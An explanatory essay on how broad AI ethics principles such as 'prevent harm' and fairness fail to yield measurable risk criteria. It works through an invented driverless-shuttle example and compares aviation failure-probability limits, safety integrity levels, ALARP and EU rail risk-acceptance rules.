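# From ethical principles for AI to measurable risk criteria in safety-critical engineering

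## What principles, requirements and risks are

Ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general statements of what AI systems should respect, such as fairness, safety or accountability. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many of them, most since 2016. Safety-critical engineering, a much older field, deals with machines whose failure can injure or kill people, and it relies on limits, tests and written evidence. Both apply when engineers put a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, into an aircraft, a train or a car. Someone then has to define what "fairness" or "prevent harm" means for that part in terms that can be tested.

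The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. Examples include an aircraft's flight controls, a car's anti-lock brakes, and automatic train protection, which brakes a train when the driver misses a signal. Some of these systems have become extremely safe. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, the report notes, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. But every system carries some risk, and the report warns against thinking of safety as something a system either has or lacks.

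### Where AI principles came from

In the standard count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers grouped the contents under eleven headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or the duty to avoid doing harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six were beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

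No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and the headings are broad. "Justice and fairness" covers non-discrimination, accessibility and the right to redress, which take quite different work to implement. Only three of the documents specifically addressed developers or designers.

Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the AI statements closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, for example, settled on a similar set: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions.

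From these four the group drew seven "key requirements", which it presented in April 2019 in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019):

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep the system under supervision
- technical robustness and safety: the system is reliable and secure, and has something to fall back on when it fails
- privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and only those with a right to the data can use them
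- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation of its decisions
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is open to people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being: it benefits everyone, later generations included
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress

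In July 2020, after a trial period, the group added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess their own systems. An engineer would describe all seven requirements as principles, because none of them comes with a test that a system could fail.

### One principle on one machine

The example in this section is a small driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre at 20 km/h. The shuttle and all its figures are invented. It has a camera and software trained on labelled street scenes, and it brakes when the software reports a pedestrian ahead. Its designers have committed to the principle "prevent harm", which the table traces through the terms engineers use. The links in the table come from *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which connects a property of a system to a measure, then a criterion, a hazard and finally a harm.

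| Term | Meaning | In the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of what an AI system should respect, with no test attached | "Prevent harm" |
| Harm | Damage to people, including injury, loss of rights and unequal treatment | The shuttle hits a pedestrian |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm | The shuttle is closing on a person whom the camera system has not reported |
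| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be | How often the shuttle would hit someone, and how badly it would hurt them |
| Measure | A procedure that assigns a number to one property of a system | The miss rate: the share of pedestrians that the camera system fails to report |
| Criterion | The value a measure must reach for the system to count as acceptable | *Blank* |
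| Requirement | A statement about a system that a test, analysis or inspection can confirm or refute | "The camera system shall report at least \_\_% of pedestrians in the shuttle's path before they are 11 metres away, by day and under street lighting" |

Engineers can work out most of the right-hand column. The 11 metres, for example, follows from the shuttle's stopping distance. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. If the software needs half a second to react, the shuttle rolls 2.8 metres before it starts to brake. If the brakes then slow it by 2 metres per second every second, which is gentle enough for standing passengers to keep their feet, it travels another 7.7 metres before it stops. The total is 10.5 metres. If the camera system first reports a pedestrian at 8 metres, the shuttle can't stop in time, so the late report has to count as a miss.

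The hazard can arise even when nothing in the shuttle is broken. The lens may be clean and the software may be running as its designers intended, but the software may still fail to report a person in a dark coat. Traditional functional safety, the systematic study of faults and failures, covers this case poorly, although it is often the case that matters for learned components. The National Academies committee points to a newer standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as intended but meet situations they can't handle.

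Engineers and ethicists use the word "harm" differently. The National Academies committee follows engineers in using it mainly for injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. Rismani and colleagues define it much more widely, to cover the adverse experiences that people have as a result of a system's operation. AI principles need the wider definition. If the camera system missed wheelchair users twice as often as people on foot, that unequal treatment would be a harm in itself, on top of any injuries.

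Risk depends on the whole shuttle and its route, whereas the miss rate describes only the camera system. Halving the speed to 10 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 10.5 metres to a little over 3 and would make any collision gentler. This lowers the risk a good deal without any change to the camera.

Taken literally, "prevent harm" would put 100% in the blank, but no real detector can be guaranteed to achieve that. A shuttle is certain never to hit anyone only if it stays in the depot, and its passengers might then drive instead. So the figure has to be lower. Suppose that ten people a day step into the shuttle's path, and that nine out of ten people whom the camera system misses get out of the way in time. If the system reports 99% of pedestrians, the shuttle hits someone about every 100 days. If it reports 99.999%, the interval is more than 270 years. Most people would want the second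 shuttle, but it may cost far more or not exist, and "prevent harm" gives no basis for choosing a figure in between.

A decision about acceptable risk fills the blank. Acceptable risk is the level of remaining risk that a responsible body has decided to permit. Such decisions are often missing in AI ethics. Only about 27% of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion.

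### How a demand reaches an engineer

Engineering requirements normally start out vague too. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition* gives the example of a thrust vector controller, which swivels a rocket engine to steer. The initial statement is only that the controller "shall provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes". The technical team then has to turn this into numerical requirements. The controller shall swivel the engine by at most 9 ± 0.1 degrees, at no more than 5 ± 0.3 degrees a second, and with a force of 40,000 ± 500 pounds. The team records the reason for each requirement, and each has an owner with the authority to approve exceptions. NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* also gives every "shall" a unique identifier, a source document and a method of verification.

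An AI principle is not defective just because it is general. The rocket engineers also started from something general, but a figure such as the controller's 9 degrees can be calculated from the vehicle and its mission, and people who disagree with it can redo the calculations. No comparable calculation leads from "prevent harm" to a miss rate.

Principles and requirements are also worded differently. In NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a goal. The checklist also warns against unverifiable terms such as "safe", "robust", "adequate" and "minimize". The Expert Group's second requirement is called technical robustness and safety, and the Commission's summary of the seven refers to "adequate" data governance and harm that can be "minimized". NASA wants a requirement about people to state which party shall do what. Under accountability, the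 Commission's summary says "Mechanisms should be put in place" without saying who should do this. The general wording is understandable because the seven requirements were written for every use of AI, and a figure that suited a shuttle would be meaningless for software that sorts job applications.

Regulators can be much more specific when they write for one kind of machine. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its terms. A car must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph. Manufacturers must meet the standard, most of them by September 2029.

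This is close to what the shuttle's designers lack. Putting a figure on a demand also makes it easier to dispute. The carmakers' trade association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider and then, in January 2025, went to court. By March 2026 the Department of Transportation was preparing an amendment that would give manufacturers two more years, though as of April the 2029 deadline still stood. A carmaker can argue that 62 mph is too fast or 2029 too soon. "Prevent harm" gives no speed or date, so a carmaker would have a hard time disputing it and a pedestrian would have a hard time holding the carmaker to it.

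In the American case, a public authority chose the figures after Congress told it to set minimum performance standards. Public authorities do not always choose them. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type-approval of fully automated vehicles, the procedure by which authorities clear a vehicle model for the market. When the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) commented on draft EU rules for driverless vehicles, it objected to a provision that let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. ETSC argued that whoever defines those criteria also decides how safe is safe enough, and that the authorities should make that decision.

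The same gap exists in the railways, which have an unusually complete procedure for managing risk. A rail company that plans a significant change to its system has to define the system, identify the hazards, analyse their consequences and choose a principle for accepting risk. It then has to derive safety requirements and show that the system meets them. In *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, Ladj and Boussif (2025) propose widening this procedure to also cover fairness, privacy and other concerns that AI raises. They call for assessing the new risks against predefined acceptance criteria, but leave the choice of those criteria to later work.

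Anyone who wants to turn a principle into a risk criterion needs to know whether the value at stake can be measured and who sets the limit. Answering one question does not answer the other. A team with enough labelled street scenes can estimate the shuttle's miss rate, but the estimate does not determine who should decide how many misses are too many. Dignity, which appears in 13 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, may present the opposite problem, because an authority could be ready to set a limit but have no agreed measure to set it on.

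## Why principles do not yield measurable criteria

The shuttle's designers have a principle, a hazard and a measure, but no criterion, and a more carefully worded principle would not have given them one. Mittelstadt offers an explanation. It concerns AI in general, dates from 2019, and comes down to four premises:

1. Governments, companies and professional bodies could agree on AI principles only because the principles are very general.
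2. The main terms, such as "fairness" and "dignity", have several reasonable meanings, and different meanings lead to different requirements.
3. AI developers have no proven method for getting from a principle to a requirement.
4. No professional body or law holds developers to any particular translation.

If all four are true, there is usually little reason to expect agreement on principles to produce measurable criteria. A team could still write a good criterion for fairness, but it could not derive the criterion from the principle, and nobody could hold the team accountable if it never wrote one.

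### Where the agreement stops

The more parties have to sign a document, the vaguer it tends to become. Mittelstadt argues that the range of people and interests involved in AI pushes any search for common values towards words like "fair" and "dignity". These are essentially contested concepts, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas whose meaning people dispute because their political and philosophical beliefs differ, not because some of them are mistaken.

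Suppose the shuttle's designers also commit to fairness. One thinks the camera system should miss wheelchair users no more often than it misses people on foot. Another is concerned with who gets hit, and thinks the system should miss wheelchair users less often than anyone else because they may find it harder to get out of the way. Both designers can sign a statement in favour of fairness, and they won't discover their disagreement until someone has to write the requirement.

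Evidence of support for a principle is therefore not evidence of support for the requirements people derive from it. Jobin and colleagues found justice and fairness in 68 of 84 documents, which is decent evidence that people value fairness but not that they want equal miss rates. Mittelstadt concludes that every step of the translation needs its own justification. Engineers could easily overlook this, because they are used to tracing each requirement back to a source. Both designers could enter "fairness" as the source of their requirement in a verification matrix like NASA's, and both entries would be in order without showing that somebody had made a choice.

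Still, generality and disagreement can't be the whole explanation. "Safe" is as general as "fair", and people disagree about how safe a car should be, yet the American braking standard contains speeds and dates. Part of the difference is that people who disagree about how safe a car should be mostly agree about what an injury is, while people who disagree about fairness also disagree about what to count. But the braking standard exists mainly because a public authority had the methods to write it and the power to impose it. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the premises about methods and enforcement.

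### Medicine, software and safety engineering

Mittelstadt defends those premises by comparing AI development with medicine, where four similar principles influence what practitioners do. Medicine has a common aim, a long professional history, tried ways of putting principles into practice, and sanctions for those who ignore them. Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks all four. But vehicles and aircraft come from a different tradition than most software, so the comparison needs checking against theirs too.

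Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers owe such duties mainly to shareholders. Safety engineering is closer to AI than to medicine in this respect. Carmakers sell to drivers, not to the pedestrians their cars might hit, and the carmakers' association was clearly not putting pedestrians first when it took NHTSA to court over automatic braking. NHTSA had nevertheless adopted a standard with figures in it, so a criterion can come from regulation without a shared aim. Regulation also helps protect patients in medicine. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals face commercial pressures and credits strict rules with keeping patients' interests from giving way to them.

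Medicine also has a long record of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history, and they may never see the effects of their decisions. Safety engineers do share one, because investigators study crashes and authorities change the rules afterwards. But much of that experience concerns parts that break. A learned component can miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken, and ISO 21448, the standard for such cases, is recent. The shuttle's engineers therefore inherit firm habits about evidence and record-keeping, but little settled practice on how many missed pedestrians to tolerate.

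Medicine and AI differ more sharply in their methods. Doctors rarely reason from principles at the bedside, because ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents have already turned the principles into something they can use. AI has methods such as value-sensitive design, which brings the values of affected people into the design process, but experience with them is mostly academic. Mittelstadt adds that such methods are largely procedural. They prompt discussion of values, but cannot easily show how far the finished system reflects them. Safety engineers can do better for physical injury, for which the railways, for instance, have a set procedure. That procedure needs a criterion for accepting risk, however, and Ladj and Boussif's version for fairness and privacy does not supply one, so AI ethics can borrow the procedure from safety engineering but not the numbers it requires.

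Medicine and software engineering differ most in accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, and the two big professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working. A vehicle manufacturer, by contrast, has to meet binding standards before it can sell its vehicles, whether or not its engineers agree with them.

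This protection does not always reach the learned component. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. One interviewee, who worked on autonomous systems, said the authorities regulated how people operated drones but not the AI on board. The rules relied on a remote pilot who could take over at any time, and the interviewee asked what would happen if the pilot flicked the switch and the drone did not react.

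The premise about enforcement has weakened since 2019, and it never held for cars or aircraft as whole machines. Rismani and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as initiatives that emphasise setting thresholds for unacceptable behaviour. Developers still have to work out what those thresholds should be. For physical safety they can turn to an established discipline, but Mittelstadt's argument has weakened much less for fairness or dignity on the same shuttle.

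### What 791 measures cover

AI ethics has many measures, and Rismani and colleagues collected 791 of them. They searched the ACM and IEEE libraries for peer-reviewed computing papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed up citations, asked three experts for additions, and stopped collecting in February 2024. They examined 593 papers in full and took the measures from the 257 they kept. For each measure they recorded the principle it served, the part of the system it assessed, the hazard and harm it pointed to, and whether it came with a criterion.

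| Principle | Number of measures | Share of all 791 | Part of the system most often assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | Data or input (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | Interaction between user and output (96.4%) |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% | Interaction between user and output (62.0%) |

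The rows add up to more than 791 because 23 measures fall under more than one principle. With each measure counted once, the top four principles account for 717 of the 791, about 90%.

Non-maleficence, the ethicists' term for "prevent harm", and responsibility are among the seven principles that share the last row. Jobin and colleagues had found each of these two in 60 of their 84 documents, so how often guidelines mention a principle is a poor indicator of how often anyone measures it. Engineers do measure safety, but they seldom present the results as AI ethics, so a search for ethics papers would miss much of that work.

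Most measures assess a part of the system on its own. Of the 791 measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% assess its output, with some overlap. Few assess the full system, and most of those concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption. This would be a serious gap for the shuttle, because measuring the camera software would not detect a change in speed.

Of all the measures, 213 (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and most of these were fairness measures that called for parity, meaning equal results for different groups. Exact parity is rarely achievable, so practitioners use rules of thumb such as the 80% rule. Under this rule, a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 male applicants, for example, it should hire at least 40 of every 100 female applicants.

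The four-fifths rule makes some sense in hiring, but it would be far too lenient for the shuttle. Suppose the camera system detects 99% of people on foot. It could then pass by detecting 79.2% of wheelchair users, missing about 21 in every 100, compared with one in every 100 people on foot. A criterion that suits one use often doesn't suit another, yet few of the papers that stated a criterion discussed what the threshold should be. Not every measure needs a threshold, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can find out which of two models is better without one, but needs one to decide whether a system is acceptable.

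Most worryingly, the researchers found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It can reveal a hazard, but it does not show how the offensive sentences affected readers. The collection also contained little on tracking a measure over time, apart from a few papers on energy use and emissions, although many harms build up gradually.

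The shuttle example has the same gap between what is measured and the harm itself. The estimates in the previous section converted a miss rate into a collision rate by assuming that nine out of ten people the system misses get out of the way. That figure was invented, but a real operator could check it against records of collisions and near misses. People who study stereotyping or loss of dignity often have no comparable records.

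The survey has limits. It excluded embodied systems (those with a physical body, such as robots and vehicles), so a paper about the shuttle would not have qualified. It also left out measures that companies use but don't publish, and sorting the measures by hazard and harm took judgement. The 26.9% figure can't be applied to the car industry, where binding standards force manufacturers to work with criteria. The survey does establish that engineers who search the AI ethics literature for a ready-made measure will find hundreds for fairness, mostly without a usable threshold, and very few of any kind for dignity.

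### Whether a measure fits its name

A measure called "fairness" may not measure fairness. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is something that researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, so they infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measure captures the concept it is named after.

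Their examples include COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate, on a scale from one to ten, the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But people commit crimes without being arrested, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

Suppose that in each of two districts, 40 out of every 100 people released from prison commit another crime within two years. The police catch half of these reoffenders in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 10%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would unfairly rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although they behave no worse. Testing the tool's accuracy against arrest records would not expose the problem.

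The shuttle's miss rate also depends on a choice about what to count, although it looks more solid. People label the pedestrians in a set of street scenes, and the engineers compare the software's reports with the labels. If the labellers also overlooked the man in the dark coat, the miss rate won't include the software's failure to report him.

More careful labelling can correct a record of whether someone was in the road, because there is a fact to check. Fairness is harder to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness is. They want people to debate these questions openly as questions of values, since the public can't easily join in once they have been turned into mathematics. Jacobs adds in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) that even people who agree on a meaning may not be able to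 measure all of it. A team that is unhappy with its fairness measure should therefore find out which problem it has. Better data may help if the measure captures an agreed idea badly, but not if it accurately captures an idea that half the team rejects.

### What designers and developers report

If Mittelstadt is right, we would expect people who build AI systems to care about principles but be unsure how to apply them. Interview studies mostly support this.

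Sanderson and colleagues held 21 interviews at CSIRO between February and April 2021. They gave each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles and asked about the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, privacy and security in 17, fairness in 10, and human-centred values in three. Participants meant different things by fairness. For one it meant training on diverse data, while another wanted the people who bear the burdens of a system to share in its benefits. Most took transparency to mean explaining a system's decisions, although the Australian principle also covers telling people that an AI system is affecting them.

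They also disagreed about accountability. One participant held that the creators of a technology are as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another argued that developers have no control over whether a system still works in ten years, and shouldn't really care. Both worked at the same organisation and had the same one-page summary in front of them. The study doesn't establish how common each view is among developers elsewhere, but it does show that a shared list of principles can leave disagreements about accountability unresolved.

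In Britain, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six for *Operationalising AI ethics*. In the survey, 91% considered it very important to design AI products ethically. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but admitted that "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Only 13% of respondents, or seven people, had used ethical design specifications, while 28% would have liked to. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which 20% had used and 24% would have liked to use. Several interviewees said they would prefer enforceable standards. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but these practitioners were asking for something close to a requirement.

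A more recent and much broader review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. It reports that practitioners know more about responsible AI than they used to, companies have made the work more routine, and toolkits and guidelines have spread. But practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often don't fit the particular application or industry. This poor fit is to be expected if criteria depend on context, as the 80% rule suggests they do.

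The evidence is limited because it consists mostly of what practitioners say about their work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, but only three observed people at work, through a method called contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

Seven years after Mittelstadt's paper, respondents to a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris still had particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures, according to *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026).

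### The step that guidance leaves out

Governments and companies have tried to put AI principles into practice. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 100 documents and websites from 29 countries, counted 121 such attempts, and concluded that effective tools and practical training were still lacking. One reason may be that about half of the attempts (61) were themselves fairly general documents: 26 sets of guidelines, 20 laws and regulations, eight standards and seven governance schemes. Tidjon and Khomh describe all four types as more abstract than tools or checklists.

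*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) turns ethics guidelines into requirements for the documentation that accompanies an AI model. These requirements are easy to check, because an inspector only has to confirm that a document contains a certain statement. But a developer could fully document a miss rate of 20% and still meet the documentation requirement.

In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) studied three methods for applying AI principles, one each from the US Department of Defense, its Defense Innovation Unit and Australia's defence science agency. In their view, all three go straight from principles to instructions without first working out what each principle requires of the system at hand.

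The Defense Innovation Unit's guidance, for example, asks whether a project has identified its end users and stakeholders, but gives no criteria for deciding who counts as a stakeholder. The shuttle project would have to decide for itself whether to include the people who live along the route or only the passengers. The Australian method does better in one respect, because it makes a named person answerable for each ethical risk, but it does not explain how that person should turn a broad heading such as "trust" into a requirement. Blanchard and colleagues argue that, in practice, difficult ethical decisions end up with researchers, developers and operators who may have no training for them.

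They identify five choices that whoever writes the guidance has to make: how to divide up the system's life cycle, whom to involve, what accountability is for, how to audit, and what to disclose. Each choice affects how people apply the principle. For instance, risks go unnoticed between reviews if the guidance divides the life cycle into too few stages, and people won't follow the guidance if there are too many.

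The same is true of the choice of measures. The researchers warn that a team that judges compliance only by quantitative measures is likely to comply superficially, because it will focus on improving its score and lose sight of what the measure was for. The shuttle's engineers could raise their score by adding training scenes that resemble the test scenes, without making the streets any safer. This risk is a good reason to use more than one measure and to ask where each came from. It is a much weaker reason to use none, since a team can also comply superficially with a written principle and is less likely to be caught.

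In a companion paper, *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose a three-step method for turning principles into ethical criteria, and want an independent ethics board with members from different groups to carry it out. Developers would then not have to interpret the principles alone, and the choice of interpretation would be visible because the board has to agree on one before anyone can apply it.

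### Principles as guides to judgement

A defender of principles can largely accept that they do not yield measurable criteria, but deny that this is a flaw. On this view, principles are meant to give people a common vocabulary and help them notice problems that no rule covers, not to serve as specifications. For example, a test engineer who takes fairness seriously may ask why the labelled street scenes contain so few wheelchair users, even though she is not required to check.

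Morley and colleagues come close to this position. They compare ethics frameworks to guardrails, which keep people from crossing certain lines but do not dictate each move. One of their examples shows why a fixed rule can be worse than judgement. Leaving race out of the training data may help to prevent discrimination when a bank assesses creditworthiness, but in medicine doing so can make a system less accurate and cause harm. Mittelstadt criticises principles, but he also regards ethics as a process and expects the disagreements to continue.

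The reply is right about what principles are for, but the evidence that they actually guide anyone's judgement is not encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues report a survey of software engineering students and professional developers by McNamara and colleagues, in which those who had read a code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct in general, which found that a code on its own had no measurable effect on misconduct. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. So principles may well guide judgement, but they seem to need the kind of enforcement that Mittelstadt complained was missing.

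A second difficulty, peculiar to machines, is that engineers must exercise their judgement in advance. A doctor can judge each patient at the bedside, but the shuttle's engineers must build into the software a decision that covers every pedestrian it will ever meet. A typical detector gives each possible pedestrian a score and reports a person only if the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the shuttle misses fewer people but brakes more often for shadows, which is unpleasant for standing passengers and dangerous for a cyclist close behind. The engineers may consider both fairness and "prevent harm" when they choose the threshold, and they may choose well. But the software can't run without one, so they have to set a number whether or not anyone has justified it to the people in the street.

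## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The shuttle's engineers have to set a detection threshold, and if nobody gives them a risk limit, they will in effect choose one themselves. Safety engineers in older industries faced the same problem long before their systems had learned components. They found several ways to set a limit, all of which require somebody to make a choice.

### Aviation's severity scale

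Aviation regulators decide how often to permit a failure based on how bad it would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures on large aircraft into five classes. Failures in the lowest class have no effect on safety, and the circular sets no limit on how often they may occur. Each of the other four classes has a matching probability term. The FAA began attaching numbers to such terms in 1982, in *AC 25.1309-1*.

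| Severity | What the failure does | Permitted probability | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | Probable | May exceed 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | At most 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | At most 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
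| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | At most 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

The limit of one in a billion came partly from accident records, which suggested that aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. European regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse, and *AMJ 25.1309*, their older guidance, bases its probability values on this record. All the systems on an aircraft therefore have a combined allowance of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the allowance, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

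The accident record is the only measurement in this chain. "No worse than before" is a decision, and European guidance describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption. The resulting limits also allow some accidents. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours. A single failure condition that just meets its limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in those 60 million hours, which fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" as something not expected in the life of the whole fleet. But if all 100 conditions just met their limits, the fleet would have about six catastrophic accidents.

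The scale also contains a judgement about how to compare deaths. A failure that kills one passenger can be classed as hazardous, with a limit 100 times looser than for a failure that kills two. Counting deaths can't justify this fixed factor, because the two limits permit the same expected number of deaths per hour only if a catastrophic accident kills 100 people. If it kills 200, the catastrophic limit permits twice as many expected deaths as the hazardous limit, and if it kills two, a fiftieth as many.

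Aviation has the best-known numerical risk limits of any industry, but the FAA doesn't rely on them alone. It doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. It also exempts emergency exits and emergency lighting from the limits, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out a probability, and prescribes design features or specific reliability tests for them instead.

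### Safety integrity levels

Elsewhere engineers often use the safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. SILs grade how dependable a protective function has to be. The standard has two sets of bands, one for functions needed no more than about once a year and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
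|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

To find the required safety integrity level (SIL), engineers compare the risk without protection to the tolerable risk. Suppose the pressure in a boiler would rise to bursting point about once in 100 years if nothing stopped it. If the owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years, the cut-off valve must fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. Tolerating only one explosion in 500,000 years would lower that limit to once in 5,000, which is SIL 3.

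The same boiler, with the same engineering, can need a different safety integrity level depending on how much risk its owner will tolerate. IEC 61508 does not prescribe that amount. It defines tolerable risk as what people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society", but others must determine what those values are.

Carmakers use a related scheme from ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For design mistakes, which include nearly all software faults, both standards mainly require more rigorous development at higher levels. A camera system could therefore carry a SIL 3 label without anyone having shown that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10 million hours.

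### As low as reasonably practicable

Once a manufacturer has met a fixed limit, the limit gives it no further reason to make its product safer. British law therefore adds a duty to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that goes back to the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), ALARP generally means that people must take a safety measure unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

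The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to show that further precautions would cost far too much for the reduction in risk they achieve.

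Suppose a second sensor would cost £40,000 over the life of a shuttle and prevent one death for every 100 shuttles fitted with it. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor is worth £20,000 per shuttle, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator can reject it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Here the cost is twice the benefit, so if the cut-off is three times, the operator must fit the sensor. HSE publishes no formula for the cut-off, but it expects a higher one where the risk is greater.

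Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), several parties decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator sets the outer limits, the operator justifies not reducing the risk further, and a court may later disagree. This also makes the operator's reasons visible, which a number alone would not. The weakness of ALARP is that two honest operators can reach different answers about the same sensor.

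### Three routes on the railways

EU rail law gives companies a choice of routes to an acceptable risk. Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013 contains the procedure that Ladj and Boussif want to widen for AI, and it recognises three:

- **Codes of practice.** The company applies a widely recognised, publicly available standard that covers the hazard. If it complies, the risk counts as acceptable.
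- **Comparison with a reference system.** The company shows that its system is at least as safe as a similar one that has proved acceptable in use, under similar conditions, and that authorities would still approve today.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with a criterion.

A 2015 amendment added figures for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours. Aviation uses the same two numbers.

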